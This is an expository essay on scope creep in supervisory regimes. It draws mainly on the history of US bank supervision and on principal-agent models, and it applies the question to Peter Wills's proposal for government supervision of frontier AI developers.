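# Scope creep in supervisory regimes and the dilution of focus on the most serious risks

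## What supervisors do and what the charge of scope creep says

Supervision is a form of government oversight in which officials have access to a firm's internal information and discretion over how to act on it. Banks are the best-known firms subject to it. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026), a critique by a law professor who once oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, traces the practice to American state governments in the early 1800s. A supervisor's remit is the set of firms it watches, the risks it looks for, and how deeply it looks into each, whether the law assigns this work or the supervisor takes it on. Scope creep is the gradual growth of a remit beyond its original purpose, either because a legislature adds duties or the supervisor's own practice widens.

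Critics say that remits grow in this way, and that the growth burdens firms and draws supervisors away from severe risks, meaning rare events that cause very large losses, such as the failure of a major bank. The complaint began in banking but has also been raised about AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes bank-style supervision for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and lists this danger among the drawbacks of doing so.

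### One examination

US banks offer companies credit lines, which are promises to lend up to some limit on demand. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators made banks hold capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquid assets against every committed line. Tarullo reports hearing that some banks now offer more lines that are "uncommitted" on paper, while informally assuring customers that the money will be there. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines to regulators, so an official who read only the standard reports would see nothing wrong.

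Suppose this bank does the same. An examiner, the agency employee who supervises particular firms, starts with documents. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on business lines and risk controls. Examiners can also request loan files, internal risk assessments and details of how the bank's models work, and they can question staff. A full examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. Here the examiner might notice that the bank has never refused a customer who drew on an uncommitted line, and ask the lending staff what they tell customers.

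Then the examiner has to make a judgement. The bank has broken no rule, but regulators wrote the rule so that banks would hold a cushion against money they will have to lend in a bad week, and this bank's cushion is too small. Two competent examiners could disagree about how much customers could draw, whether they would all draw at once, whether the management knows, and whether the problem is big enough to raise given everything else the team has found.

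If an examiner raises a problem, the bank receives a supervisory finding, which is a written demand that it correct the problem. US agencies call this a "matter requiring attention", and the Federal Reserve calls the urgent kind a "matter requiring immediate attention". Agencies issue ordinary findings routinely and, as Tarullo notes, a finding has no immediate consequences. But if the bank ignores it, supervisors can take formal action, hold the problem against the bank in its rating, or both.

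The main US rating system is CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5, usually once a year. A bank with a poor rating pays higher deposit insurance premiums and must seek approval before it changes its directors or senior managers. A commercial bank also needs an overall 1 or 2, or the equivalent in another rating system, to share an owner with an investment bank. Since 1966 the federal agencies have also had the legal power to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and since 1978 they have been able to impose fines. The phrase "unsafe or unsound" is broad and gives supervisors much of their discretion. The agencies can also hold up a merger, and Tarullo observes that banks become notably more diligent about supervisors' complaints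 when they have a merger application pending.

### Why rules are not enough

In most regulation, the state simply writes rules and inspectors check whether firms obey them. Woods (2026), the head of the UK's banking supervisor, gives food standards and workplace safety as examples in the speech *Clinical supervision*, and calls the closer supervision of banks a "peculiar arrangement" in a capitalist economy.

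Tarullo attributes this peculiarity to what officials can measure. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but no instrument measures a bank's chance of failure, so a rule that capped this chance at 1% would be unenforceable. Regulators instead write rules about things they can observe, such as capital, and a bank can satisfy those rules while defeating their purpose. The first international capital rules required no capital against credit lines of up to a year and gave longer ones a 50% risk weight. Banks responded by writing many lines that ran for just under a year. On Tarullo's account, the distinctive job of supervision is to catch such avoidance, and so to protect the balance between lending and safety that the rules were meant to strike.

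In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) avoid tying supervision to any one job, and they reject as too narrow any definition that reduces it to checking compliance. In their history of the American system, supervisors have used their discretion to choose among aims that include law enforcement, crisis response, consumer protection and anti-discrimination, and their choices have changed over time.

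Some of those aims belong to conduct supervision, which covers how firms treat customers and markets. The credit-line example is prudential supervision, which aims to keep financial firms solvent and able to pay what they owe. A bank that sells overpriced insurance may harm thousands of customers and still be financially sound. Woods groups conduct regulation with food and workplace safety, while prudential supervisors focus on the health of the firm itself, because the deposits that people use as money are the bank's debts. One agency may do both kinds of work, and some of the growth that critics call creep consists of conduct tasks done by prudential supervisors.

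### Wills's proposal and the danger he names

Wills argues that governments do not yet know which risks from frontier AI will turn out to be real, and that detailed rules written now would soon be out of date. Supervision would let officials learn about the technology from inside the companies and hold off on rigid rules until they understood more. A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would then receive regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more where something worried them, and observe internal meetings. They would also learn of unannounced models that a company used internally. At first they might only spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes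 or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Financial supervision is already a model in the debate over AI regulation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, patterned on the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Wills names several risks in his own proposal. Supervisors may grow too close to the industry, leak its secrets or use their discretion arbitrarily. Their remit may also widen over time, which could cost firms more and risk "diluting focus on the most serious risks". He judges that none of these is strong enough to undermine the case. He gives no example or data for the danger of expanding scope, but to limit it he proposes defining the scope clearly, beginning with the developers of the most capable systems,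 concentrating on the most serious risks, and leaving to other regulators what they can handle better.

His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, contains a test that could strengthen this remedy. Governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills applies the test to the decision to supervise an industry at all, but a legislature could also apply it to each new task. Privacy and discrimination are likely to be added to an AI supervisor's remit, and both would struggle to pass the test wherever ordinary rules and courts can deal with them. If no other body actually deals with them, though, the pressure to hand them to the supervisor will be hard to resist.

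Wills recommends supervision partly because officials can adjust it as they learn and scale it up quickly, but the same freedom lets a remit drift. Some growth in the remit would be intended, so a critic who complains of scope creep has to distinguish that growth from drift.

### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

The charge of scope creep is that supervisors' remits expand, the burden on firms rises, and supervisors focus less on the most serious risks. Each of these can happen without the others. An agency that takes on a new task and the staff to do it has a wider remit but no less attention for severe risks. A firm's burden can rise even if the remit doesn't change, because examiners can ask for more paperwork on the same subject.

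One could show that a remit has expanded by comparing statutes, examination manuals and the topics of findings over time, but it is hard to choose a starting point. Tarullo complains that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, and that the agencies have not supplied a guiding principle of their own. If Conti-Brown and Vanatta are right that no settlement has lasted, "beyond its original purpose" has no fixed meaning in American banking, and anyone who alleges creep must say which purpose they mean and why supervisors should be held to it. A new AI supervisor would be easier to judge for scope creep if its founding statute stated a purpose.

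Evidence of burden would show how much more money and staff time firms spend because of supervision, and what useful lending or products they give up. Firms hold most of these figures and have an interest in reporting high ones. Tarullo also points out that a bank knows at once when a supervisor overreaches and can complain to the agency or to a friendly member of Congress, while the public seldom learns that a supervisor has missed something until a bank fails. The volume of complaints is therefore a poor guide to whether supervisors more often overreach or miss problems.

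Dilution, a fall in attention to severe risks because other tasks take it up, is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires evidence of both the fall and its cause. The best evidence would be records of how examiners spent their hours before and after a new task arrived, with staff size held constant, and some measure of whether they then missed more of the serious problems. Agencies keep most of this information confidential. The public instead gets official reviews after a failure, and Tarullo warns that these reveal nothing about the banks that good supervision saved and are written with hindsight. A long list of minor findings at a failed bank does not prove that minor work displaced work on severe risks. An added task may even help, since an examiner who looks into customer complaints may discover that the bank's controls are bad everywhere.

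### Where a remit can grow

Growth in the number of firms is the easiest kind to see. The closest supervision is expensive. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A supervisor can afford that for a handful of firms, and only a handful of US companies now work at the frontier of AI. But a fixed threshold of computing power will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, and supervisors will have less time for each one unless their budget grows too.

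A supervisor's remit can also expand to cover more kinds of risk at the same firms. Conti-Brown and Vanatta note that supervisors now have more responsibilities than they had in 1954, "from cyber security to civil rights". Each subject may then get a smaller share of an examiner's time.

Supervisors can scrutinise a firm's internal processes more closely without a new law and without covering new firms or risks, so this kind of growth is the hardest to spot from outside. Tarullo describes examiners who issue findings on relatively minor matters to show their superiors that they are doing their job, or who press every bank to adopt some notional "best practice" even when a bank's own method contains the risk equally well. Wills's AI supervisors, whose first task would be to spread good practice among developers, could fall into the same habit.

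Yet not all attention to process is creep. Woods points out that supervisors cannot watch everything a bank does, so they have to rely on its own governance and systems to detect trouble. But Woods wants supervisors to keep out of day-to-day commercial management, remarking that patients would rightly distrust a doctor who recommended a brand of car. That boundary rules out the flagrant cases, but it does not settle how supervisors should divide their hours between a bank's risk committee and the risks themselves. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, appear to have got that division wrong.

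### Other causes of the same neglect

A supervisor can miss a severe risk even if its remit has not grown. One possible cause is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry's interests, because they hope for a job there or have long worked with its managers, and go easy on problems they could have pursued. Woods thinks the danger is unusually high in banking because supervisors and banks are in such close and continuous contact. Tarullo doubts the simple claim that hoping for a bank job makes examiners lenient, arguing that banks are more likely to hire rigorous examiners than compliant ones.

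Lack of resources is a third explanation, and a strong one in American banking. The combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. By Tarullo's count, the number of examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, grew by about 27% over the same period. The work also became harder as large banks moved into complex trading. When Signature Bank failed in 2023, its supervisor put much of the blame for its own weak oversight on unfilled posts and inexperienced staff.

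The pattern of findings can help to distinguish these causes, though only roughly. Scope creep should produce many findings but few on the gravest risks. Thin resources should produce delays and gaps in all areas. Capture should produce leniency, though a captured supervisor might also issue many harmless findings to hide this. The remedies differ more sharply. Rotating examiners between firms, or making them wait some years before they join one, addresses capture but does not shorten an overlong list of duties. Cutting the list would free some time at an overstretched agency, but at a captured one it could give the industry what it had been asking for.

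## How remits grow: new statutes and wide discretion

The duties of American bank supervisors have built up over some 160 years. Congress added many of them by statute, usually after a crisis or a scandal. Supervisors added others by interpreting broad phrases in the law more widely.

### A narrow job that widened at once

Before the Civil War, state-chartered banks issued their own paper money. The cost of the war severely strained this system within months, and Congress responded with laws in 1863 and 1864 that created nationally chartered banks. These banks had to back their notes with US government bonds and file quarterly reports. The new Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) could send examiners to inspect them, but Congress gave little guidance on what examiners should look for.

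The original purpose of bank supervision was to make banknotes safe, and the bonds backing the notes almost achieved that by themselves. Conti-Brown and Vanatta show how quickly examiners moved beyond it. In 1869 the Comptroller, Hiland Hulburd, repeated a saying among bankers that the government should secure the currency and leave the rest of their business alone. He disagreed. He argued that a bank's ability to redeem its notes depended on its reserves and the quality of its loans, so supervisors had to put some restrictions on lending too. By the 1870s few examination reports dealt specifically with banknotes. Examiners wrote instead about the cashier's competence, the state of the books and the loans, and whether the safe had burglar-proof doors. A New York magazine, the *Financier*, complained that no law had ever created the office of bank examiner.

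Hulburd reasoned that when something supervisors must protect depends on something else, they must watch that too. The same reasoning has supported much of the growth in remits since. It was sound in this case because depositors were becoming more important to banks than noteholders, and the bonds that backed the notes did nothing to protect depositors from bad loans. But nearly everything a bank does affects its finances somehow, so the reasoning sets no obvious limit on what supervisors should watch.

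### Laws that followed bank failures

The banking panics of the early 1930s led Congress to insure deposits and to create another federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), to protect the insurance fund. But for decades the agencies' formal penalties were too severe to use often. The Comptroller could close a national bank, and the FDIC could end a bank's insurance, which would soon force it to close.

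After a run of bank failures in the mid-1960s, Congress passed the 1966 law that let the agencies remove bank officials and order banks to stop unsafe or unsound practices. The 1978 law that added fines followed the collapse of Franklin National Bank in 1974 and a scandal over overdrafts that Bert Lance, President Carter's budget director, had run up at a Georgia bank. That law also required the agencies to set uniform standards for examinations, and they responded with the rating system that became CAMELS.

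These laws mostly gave supervisors stronger powers over subjects they already watched, but the extra power also made a wider remit practical. An examiner who can threaten a fine or a poor rating has more influence over a bank's loan paperwork than one who can only threaten to close the bank, because nobody believes the threat of closure.

The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which about a thousand mortgage lenders failed, led Congress to give bank supervisors more duties. Supervisors had let many insolvent lenders stay open, so in 1991 Congress required the agencies to sort banks by how much capital they held and to take certain steps as a bank fell into a lower category. According to Tarullo, Congress also told them to set standards on subjects including internal controls, loan documentation, exposure to interest rates, asset growth and pay. The 1991 law reduced supervisors' discretion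 over when to act but gave them more subjects to examine. The law required these standards to be binding regulations, but in 1994 Congress let the agencies write them as looser guidelines instead and still demand a plan from a bank that fell short.

Congress responded to the financial crisis of 2007–2009 with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required supervisors to consider the stability of the whole financial system as well as individual banks. The Act also gave examiners more to check by requiring the largest banking groups to undergo stress tests, plan for their own orderly failure, limit their exposure to any one trading partner and meet formal standards for risk management.

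### Laws that gave supervisors other work

Other statutes had little to do with bank failure. In the late 1960s Congress held hearings on how Americans used secret foreign bank accounts to evade tax and hide the proceeds of crime. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 then required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and bank supervisors took on the job of checking that they did. In 1986 Congress required the agencies to review each bank's compliance procedures at every examination.

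Consumer protection became part of bank supervision with the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which required lenders to disclose the true cost of credit. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules, and all the bank supervisors had to check compliance. The Fair Housing Act of the same year banned discrimination in mortgage lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 extended the ban to other kinds of credit, but at first covered only discrimination based on sex or marital status.

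The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 was a response to redlining, the practice of refusing to lend in Black neighbourhoods. Besides looking for violations, supervisors had to rate each bank on its lending in low-income areas and consider the rating when the bank applied to merge or expand. Community groups could comment, which gave banks a reason to win their support before applying.

Congress never told supervisors how to rank these aims against the safety of banks. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta, supervisors decided for themselves and usually put safety first. In 1977 the Comptroller found that 97% of national banks were violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to some extent, but supervisors preferred to ask banks to correct the violations voluntarily. Examiners' work therefore changed less than a reader of the statutes would think.

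### What Congress took away

Congress has removed some supervisory duties. In 1994 it abolished most of the limits on banking across state lines, so supervisors no longer had to enforce them. It has also let examiners visit small banks less often. The 1991 law required a full examination every year but allowed 18 months between visits to sound banks with less than $100 million in assets. By 2018 Congress had raised that ceiling to $3 billion.

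The largest task taken from prudential supervisors was transferred to another agency. Dodd-Frank gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the job of supervising how banks with more than $10 billion in assets comply with federal consumer finance law. The government as a whole ended up doing more consumer supervision than before.

Repealing a law can add to supervisors' work. In 1999 Congress ended the Depression-era ban on common ownership of commercial and investment banks, but only for groups whose banks were "well managed", a term it defined by their supervisory rating. A flat prohibition needs little judgement to enforce, but after 1999 an examiner's opinion of a bank's management helped to decide what businesses its owner could enter.

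Conti-Brown and Vanatta call the period from the New Deal to the 1980s "a virtually one-way congressional ratchet". Presidents have often countered this expansion through their appointees, who narrowed what supervisors did in practice in 1977–2008 and 2017–2021. Regulators have done the same since 2025. But when appointees neglect a duty that remains in law, their successors can easily take it up again.

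### Why laws pile up

This pattern extends beyond banking. Adam, Hurka and colleagues argue in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that democracies in general make policies faster than they end them. To measure this, they draw a grid for each area of policy, with the problems a government might address, such as a particular air pollutant, on one side and the tools it might use, such as a tax or a legal limit, on the other. They then calculate what share of the grid a country has filled. Unlike a count of laws or pages, this share does not rise when a new law merely replaces an old one.

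The research covers environmental, social and "morality" policy (such as gambling and prostitution) in 21 wealthy countries from the 1970s on. Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach (2023), in *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, give the example of Italy's environmental policy, which filled 5% of the grid in 1976 and 37% in 2018. Nobody appears to have drawn such a grid for bank supervision, so applying the research to banks is an analogy, though the American history fits it well.

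*Policy Accumulation* (2019) attributes the growth to outside pressures such as new technology, the incentives of politicians who compete for votes, and a tendency of rules to generate more rules. Policies are rarely removed because, as Hinterleitner and colleagues explain, they create groups with an interest in keeping them and often give those groups the means to organise. The Community Reinvestment Act, for example, gave neighbourhood groups a say in bank mergers. Consumer law created a similar interest inside banks, where compliance became a profession in the late 1970s. Those who would gain from repeal, such as shareholders who would save a little on each examination, may have less reason to campaign.

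The accumulated rules are not necessarily bad. Adam and colleagues think that most people are glad not to live under the environmental policy of the 1950s, and they consider large-scale deregulation misguided. They worry that legislators get credit for passing a law and pay little attention to the officials who must carry it out. Without extra staff, those officials fall behind or enforce selectively. On this view, a legislature that adds a duty to a supervisor's remit without adding examiners changes the supervisor's priorities without saying which work should get less attention.

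### Counting pages and people

In their speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012), two Bank of England officials, used page counts to show how financial regulation had grown. The Glass-Steagall Act, the main American law after the crash of 1929, ran to 37 pages, while Dodd-Frank ran to 848 and called for almost 400 further sets of rules. By July 2012 agencies had finished a third of these, which filled another 8,843 pages.

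Staff numbers rose as well. In 1935 the main federal agencies and the Federal Reserve's regional banks had about 4,500 regulators, one for every three banks. By 2012 they had about 18,500, or three for every bank. In Britain, fewer than 80 people supervised financial firms in 1979, and the number had since grown almost fortyfold.

These figures show that the state devotes far more effort to regulating finance than it once did, but they are a poor measure of supervisors' remits. Page counts measure the length of rules, and a long rule may leave an examiner with less to decide. The American staff totals include the Securities and Exchange Commission, which mainly oversees securities markets, and by 2012 Britain's regulator also covered insurers, brokers and the treatment of customers. Staff only quadrupled, but the ratio of regulators to banks rose ninefold because the number of banks fell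 (the figures imply a drop from about 13,500 to about 6,200). The remaining banks are also far bigger.

Haldane and Madouros show how much more data supervisors now have to look at. British banks first filed regular returns in 1974, with around 150 entries. George Blunden, later the Bank of England's deputy governor, wrote of the proposal for these returns that "we may miss the wood from the trees". By 2012 the banks were filling in more than 7,500 cells of data.

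More detailed measures of capital did not always help to identify weak banks. Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 very large banks, 37 of which failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis. A simple ratio of capital to total assets distinguished those 37 from the survivors, but the complex risk-weighted ratio that regulators relied on did not. Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio did better than the simple one.

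In the speech, Haldane wanted a smaller rulebook applied by more experienced supervisors using more judgement, according to the Bank of England's 2012 summary. Some readers took it as an argument for fewer examiners. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, reported that it had been "widely misunderstood". Haldane's page counts are sometimes quoted in favour of a narrower remit, but he wanted to give supervisors more discretion.

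### How far "unsafe or unsound" can stretch

Congress did not define "unsafe or unsound" when it passed the 1966 law. During debate on the bill, John Horne, whose agency supervised savings and loan associations, defined the term as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that could, if it continued, bring abnormal risk or loss to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance fund. This definition is broad because it lets supervisors turn common practice into a standard and requires only a possibility of loss, however small. In 1978 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit accepted similar wording in a case about a bank in Eden, South Dakota.

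The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, took a narrower view in 1981. Gulf Federal, a Louisiana savings association, had charged borrowers slightly more interest than their contracts allowed by changing how it counted the days in a year. Its supervisor ordered it to repay the borrowers, arguing that the practice exposed the association to lawsuits and could damage public confidence in it. The court rejected the order because the practice had no reasonably direct effect on the association's financial soundness. The judges warned that the supervisor would become a "proctor for public opinion" if it could act whenever the public might think a contract unfair.

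*Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023) calls this ruling the leading precedent and summarises its test as covering practices that "threaten the financial integrity" of a bank. Newell, a bank lawyer and fellow of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wants supervision to keep to that test. Not all other courts followed it, so the phrase had no settled meaning before 2025.

The choice of reading matters most for everyday faults. For example, if a bank has plenty of capital but untidy loan files, an examiner could call the filing unsound under Horne's definition, because prudent banks keep good records and poor records might one day lead to a loss. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, the examiner would have to show how the files endangered the bank's finances. That may be possible if nobody can tell which loans have collateral, but not if the files are only missing a few signatures.

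Courts rarely decide such questions, however, because most supervision stops short of a formal order. Newell points out that supervisory findings have no explicit basis in statute and were created by the agencies as an internal procedure. An examiner who issues a finding doesn't have to prove an unsafe practice to a judge, and a bank that will face the same agency next year has good reason to comply. A narrow legal definition may therefore do little to limit a remit unless it also applies to findings. The lack of an explicit statutory basis doesn't make findings illegitimate, since Congress has allowed the agencies since 1994 to demand that banks correct some failures to meet mere guidelines.

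### Reputational risk and the closing of accounts

Bank regulators later revived, in another form, the argument that had failed in the Gulf Federal case. In 1995 the Federal Reserve sent its examiners a letter listing the risks to consider at each bank: credit, market, liquidity, operational, legal and reputational risk. Reputational risk is the danger that bad publicity about a bank's practices, true or not, will drive away customers, reduce revenue or lead to expensive lawsuits. The OCC adopted a similar category at about the same time.

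Damage to a bank's reputation can cause it to fail. Tarullo describes how, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, customers and investors also withdrew money from banks that seemed similar, and two of them, Signature and First Republic, failed as well. People feared for these banks' solvency for reasons that examiners could check, such as large uninsured deposits and unrecognised losses on bonds. The 1995 definition, however, covered publicity about any business practice, including a bank's choice of customers.

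In 2011 the FDIC published an article for bankers about companies that process payments for merchants. It warned of risks, including reputational risk, and listed types of merchant it associated with high-risk activity. The list included both Ponzi schemes and lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun and tobacco dealers. In 2013 the Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that gave fraudulent merchants access to customers' accounts. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were closing their accounts under pressure from supervisors. In 2014 the FDIC withdrew its list and a group of payday lenders sued the agencies.

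Supervisors could have led banks to close payday lenders' accounts without ordering them to. Such an account might earn a bank a few thousand dollars a year. If an examiner asks twice why the bank keeps it, the bank's managers will weigh that income against the risk of a worse rating or a delayed merger, and close the account. The decision is formally voluntary, and the law on confidential supervisory information keeps the conversation secret.

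This secrecy makes it hard to say how often it happened. In 2015 the FDIC's inspector general reported no evidence that the agency had used its list to target banks, but said some bankers had read the list as discouragement. Banks also close accounts because they suspect fraud, or because checking a customer for money laundering costs more than the account brings in. Businesses that lose an account often receive no explanation, and may blame a supervisor who had nothing to do with it.

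In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, issued letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association, a gun owners' lobby group. The association sued, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that it had plausibly alleged that Vullo coerced companies to punish its political speech. The ruling let the lawsuit proceed but did not decide whether she had done so. Still, the case shows how far the use of reputational risk had moved from concern about a bank's solvency. By the time of the ruling, cryptocurrency companies were making complaints like those of the payday lenders. Federal regulators have since removed reputational risk from their examinations.

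### Climate risk

Climate change raises a similar problem, because a phrase such as "climate risk" can describe a financial danger or a policy goal. A bank with many mortgages on a coast that floods more each decade may lose money, and examiners have always looked at the value of collateral. Asking banks to lend less to oil companies to reduce emissions serves a policy goal.

American officials have disagreed about how far supervisors should address climate change. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, said that climate change was important but "not principally for the Fed". Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, argued in 2019 that officials could begin to identify how disasters and sudden falls in property values might spread losses. Sarah Bloom Raskin, later nominated to lead bank supervision at the Fed, went further and wanted regulators to use their powers to speed the move away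 from high-emission investments. Her nomination failed in 2022 after Senator Joe Manchin objected to these views.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta think that supervisors are already responsible for this risk, whatever Congress decides, because the public will blame them if climate losses make banks fail. That is a good reason to examine the losses but a much weaker reason to steer credit, since blame for a future crisis does not give an official authority over national energy policy. Conti-Brown and Vanatta themselves expect that if Congress ordered examiners to punish banks over climate goals, examiners might put safety first and neglect the order, as they did with fair housing.

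### Who wants remits to grow

The most familiar explanation for growing remits is blame. After a bank fails or a scandal breaks, members of Congress accuse supervisors of being "asleep at the switch" and then give them more to do. The 1991 law fits this pattern closely. But blame can also make an agency want to do less. After frauds in the early 1880s embarrassed the Comptroller's office, Comptroller John Jay Knox told Congress that an examiner who visited for a day or two could not be expected to uncover forged loans and false accounts. He thought directors should watch their own staff and examiners should watch the directors. This attempt to narrow the job failed after later panics and scandals, because neither the directors nor private associations of banks could provide the stability the public demanded.

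Financial crises explain the laws of the 1860s, 1930s, 1991 and 2010, but not the consumer and civil rights duties, most of which Congress added during a long period when few banks failed. Conti-Brown and Vanatta suggest that this calm helped cause the growth in duties, because supervisors seemed to have bank failures under control and so Congress gave them other problems to solve. Examiners were a convenient choice because they were already inside the banks with access to their records. Giving them a difficult problem also spared legislators from settling it in detail.

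Agency ambition does not always explain why remits grow. Marriner Eccles, who led the Federal Reserve under Franklin Roosevelt, wanted it to be the only federal bank supervisor. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, published in American Affairs, notes that people commonly describe his campaign as a power grab, but it would mainly have moved existing duties from one agency to another.

The Fed's pursuit of Transamerica is a better example of an agency trying to extend its remit. Transamerica was a holding company that owned banks in several western states and many other businesses, including a salmon cannery. In the 1940s the three federal supervisors told it to stop buying banks. It ignored them because no law clearly let them supervise a holding company. The Fed tried to use antitrust law instead, but an appeals court overturned that attempt in 1953. Congress provided the missing authority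 in 1956, and in 1970 it closed a loophole for companies that owned only one bank. The Fed gained a larger remit, but it also had a good argument for one. A supervisor who sees only the bank can miss risks elsewhere in the group, and holding companies had hidden risks this way before the Great Depression.

When Congress offered supervisors consumer and civil rights work, by contrast, they often resisted. In 1971 the FDIC told examiners to leave all mention of truth-in-lending out of their main reports and to file the papers in separate envelopes, partly because lawsuits under the act might threaten a bank's solvency. That same year the Comptroller told Congress that no system of bank records could produce useful data on housing discrimination. Officials who wanted to expand their agencies would have welcomed these duties. The evidence suggests that agencies seek powers that help them do the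 job as they already understand it, and accept other tasks because Congress insists.

### When is growth excessive?

Some growth in remits is necessary because the dangers to banks change. When the Federal Reserve listed the functions of bank supervision in 1954, no criminal could rob a bank from another continent. In 2016 thieves broke into the computer systems of Bangladesh's central bank, sent false payment orders in its name and stole $81 million. A supervisor's job is to notice what could ruin a bank, so it has to include such attacks even though they were not part of the original remit. Critics therefore need a way to tell necessary growth from scope creep.

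Tarullo derives limits on supervisors' discretion from how their role has changed. In the 1960s few detailed rules limited the risks that banks took. Supervisors decided bank by bank how to balance more lending against more failures, probably without stating the balance they had chosen. The agencies adopted their first binding capital rule only in 1985. Today such rules fill several volumes, and the officials who write them decide how much safety to require. The supervisors' role is to stop banks from defeating those choices. Tarullo therefore argues that where a rule already covers a subject, supervisors should not quietly demand more than it does. Nor should they dictate how a bank organises its risk management if its own method works, or push it towards or away from lawful business that does not directly affect its safety and that no statute or formal rule covers.

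Cybersecurity passes this test. Capital rules require a cushion against losses on loans and investments, but a bank must also be able to keep accurate records and make payments, and an attack can destroy both abilities within hours. Although cybersecurity belongs in the remit, an examiner would go too far by insisting that every bank adopt the same security committee regardless of its results. Losses on flooded property also pass the test, but discouraging loans to oil companies for the sake of the climate does not. Reputational risk passes if an examiner can explain how publicity would lead depositors to withdraw their money, but not if the only objection is that many people dislike a customer.

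The test leaves room for argument, as Tarullo acknowledges. "Directly" is a matter of degree, and a determined examiner can usually describe some way an unpopular customer could lead to a loss. Where no rule exists, as with the liquidity of many smaller banks, supervisors must still decide for themselves how to balance lending and safety. But under the test they would have to state which rule they are protecting or what loss they fear, and a superior could check the answer.

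It is less useful for duties that Congress imposes, because it lets supervisors pursue whatever a statute covers. A legislature considering a new duty would get more help from Wills's question of whether any other form of regulation could achieve the objective. The Truth in Lending Act might have failed that test, because it let borrowers sue and Senator William Proxmire expected it to be largely self-enforcing. Checks against money laundering would be easier to justify as a supervisory duty, because customers who launder money through a bank would not sue it for allowing them to.

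## Why added tasks take time from rare, severe risks

Even a worthwhile new duty takes examiners' time away from other work. Economists study this problem with models of an agent, who does the work, and a principal, who assigns it and judges the results. An examiner is the agent of the agency's leaders, and the agency is the agent of Congress. The models show when added tasks draw effort away from the most important one and when they do no harm.

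### Effort moves to what superiors can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Earlier models of incentives usually gave the agent a single task, so they could not represent this objection.

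In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides attention among several tasks. The principal cannot see how the agent divides it and has only imperfect measures of the results, with none for some tasks. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to each measured result. How burdensome the agent finds the work depends only on the total attention supplied, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome. The agent will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and, up to that limit, doesn't mind how the principal wants the hours divided.

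Suppose there are two tasks. The agent gives them t₁ and t₂ hours, and earns bonuses of a₁ and a₂ per hour's worth of results. The agent chooses the hours that maximise

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the cost of the total attention. An agent who works on both tasks must gain the same from one more hour on either, which requires a₁ = a₂. If nobody can measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and then any positive bonus on the first task moves all the agent's attention there.

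Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a builder and cares about both speed, which is easy to measure, and careful work, which isn't. They assume that the job is worth nothing if the builder gives no attention to careful work. They prove that the best contract then contains no bonus for speed, even though the homeowner values speed, because a bonus would make the builder rush and leave the job worthless. A builder on a flat fee will do a normal amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks. More generally, a principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second will work.

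Like the builder's careful work, an examiner's work on severe risks is hard to measure. At the end of a year, an agency can count the examinations its staff completed, the findings they issued and the deadlines they met, but not the failures they prevented. A bank with a dangerous weakness may look healthy for years. Examiners don't earn a bonus for each finding, but promotions and reprimands can have a similar effect. In the model, adding a countable task draws effort away from other work only if the task is rewarded. If an agency added a task without judging anyone by it, its examiners would still divide their time as the agency wished, but few agencies would trust their staff to do work that nobody checks.

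### Agencies with several missions

Because officials' pay depends so little on results, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) studies a different motive. Officials in its model work hard because good results persuade others, such as future employers, that they are talented. This motive is weaker when an agency pursues several missions, since its results then reveal less about any official's ability. It is weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing.

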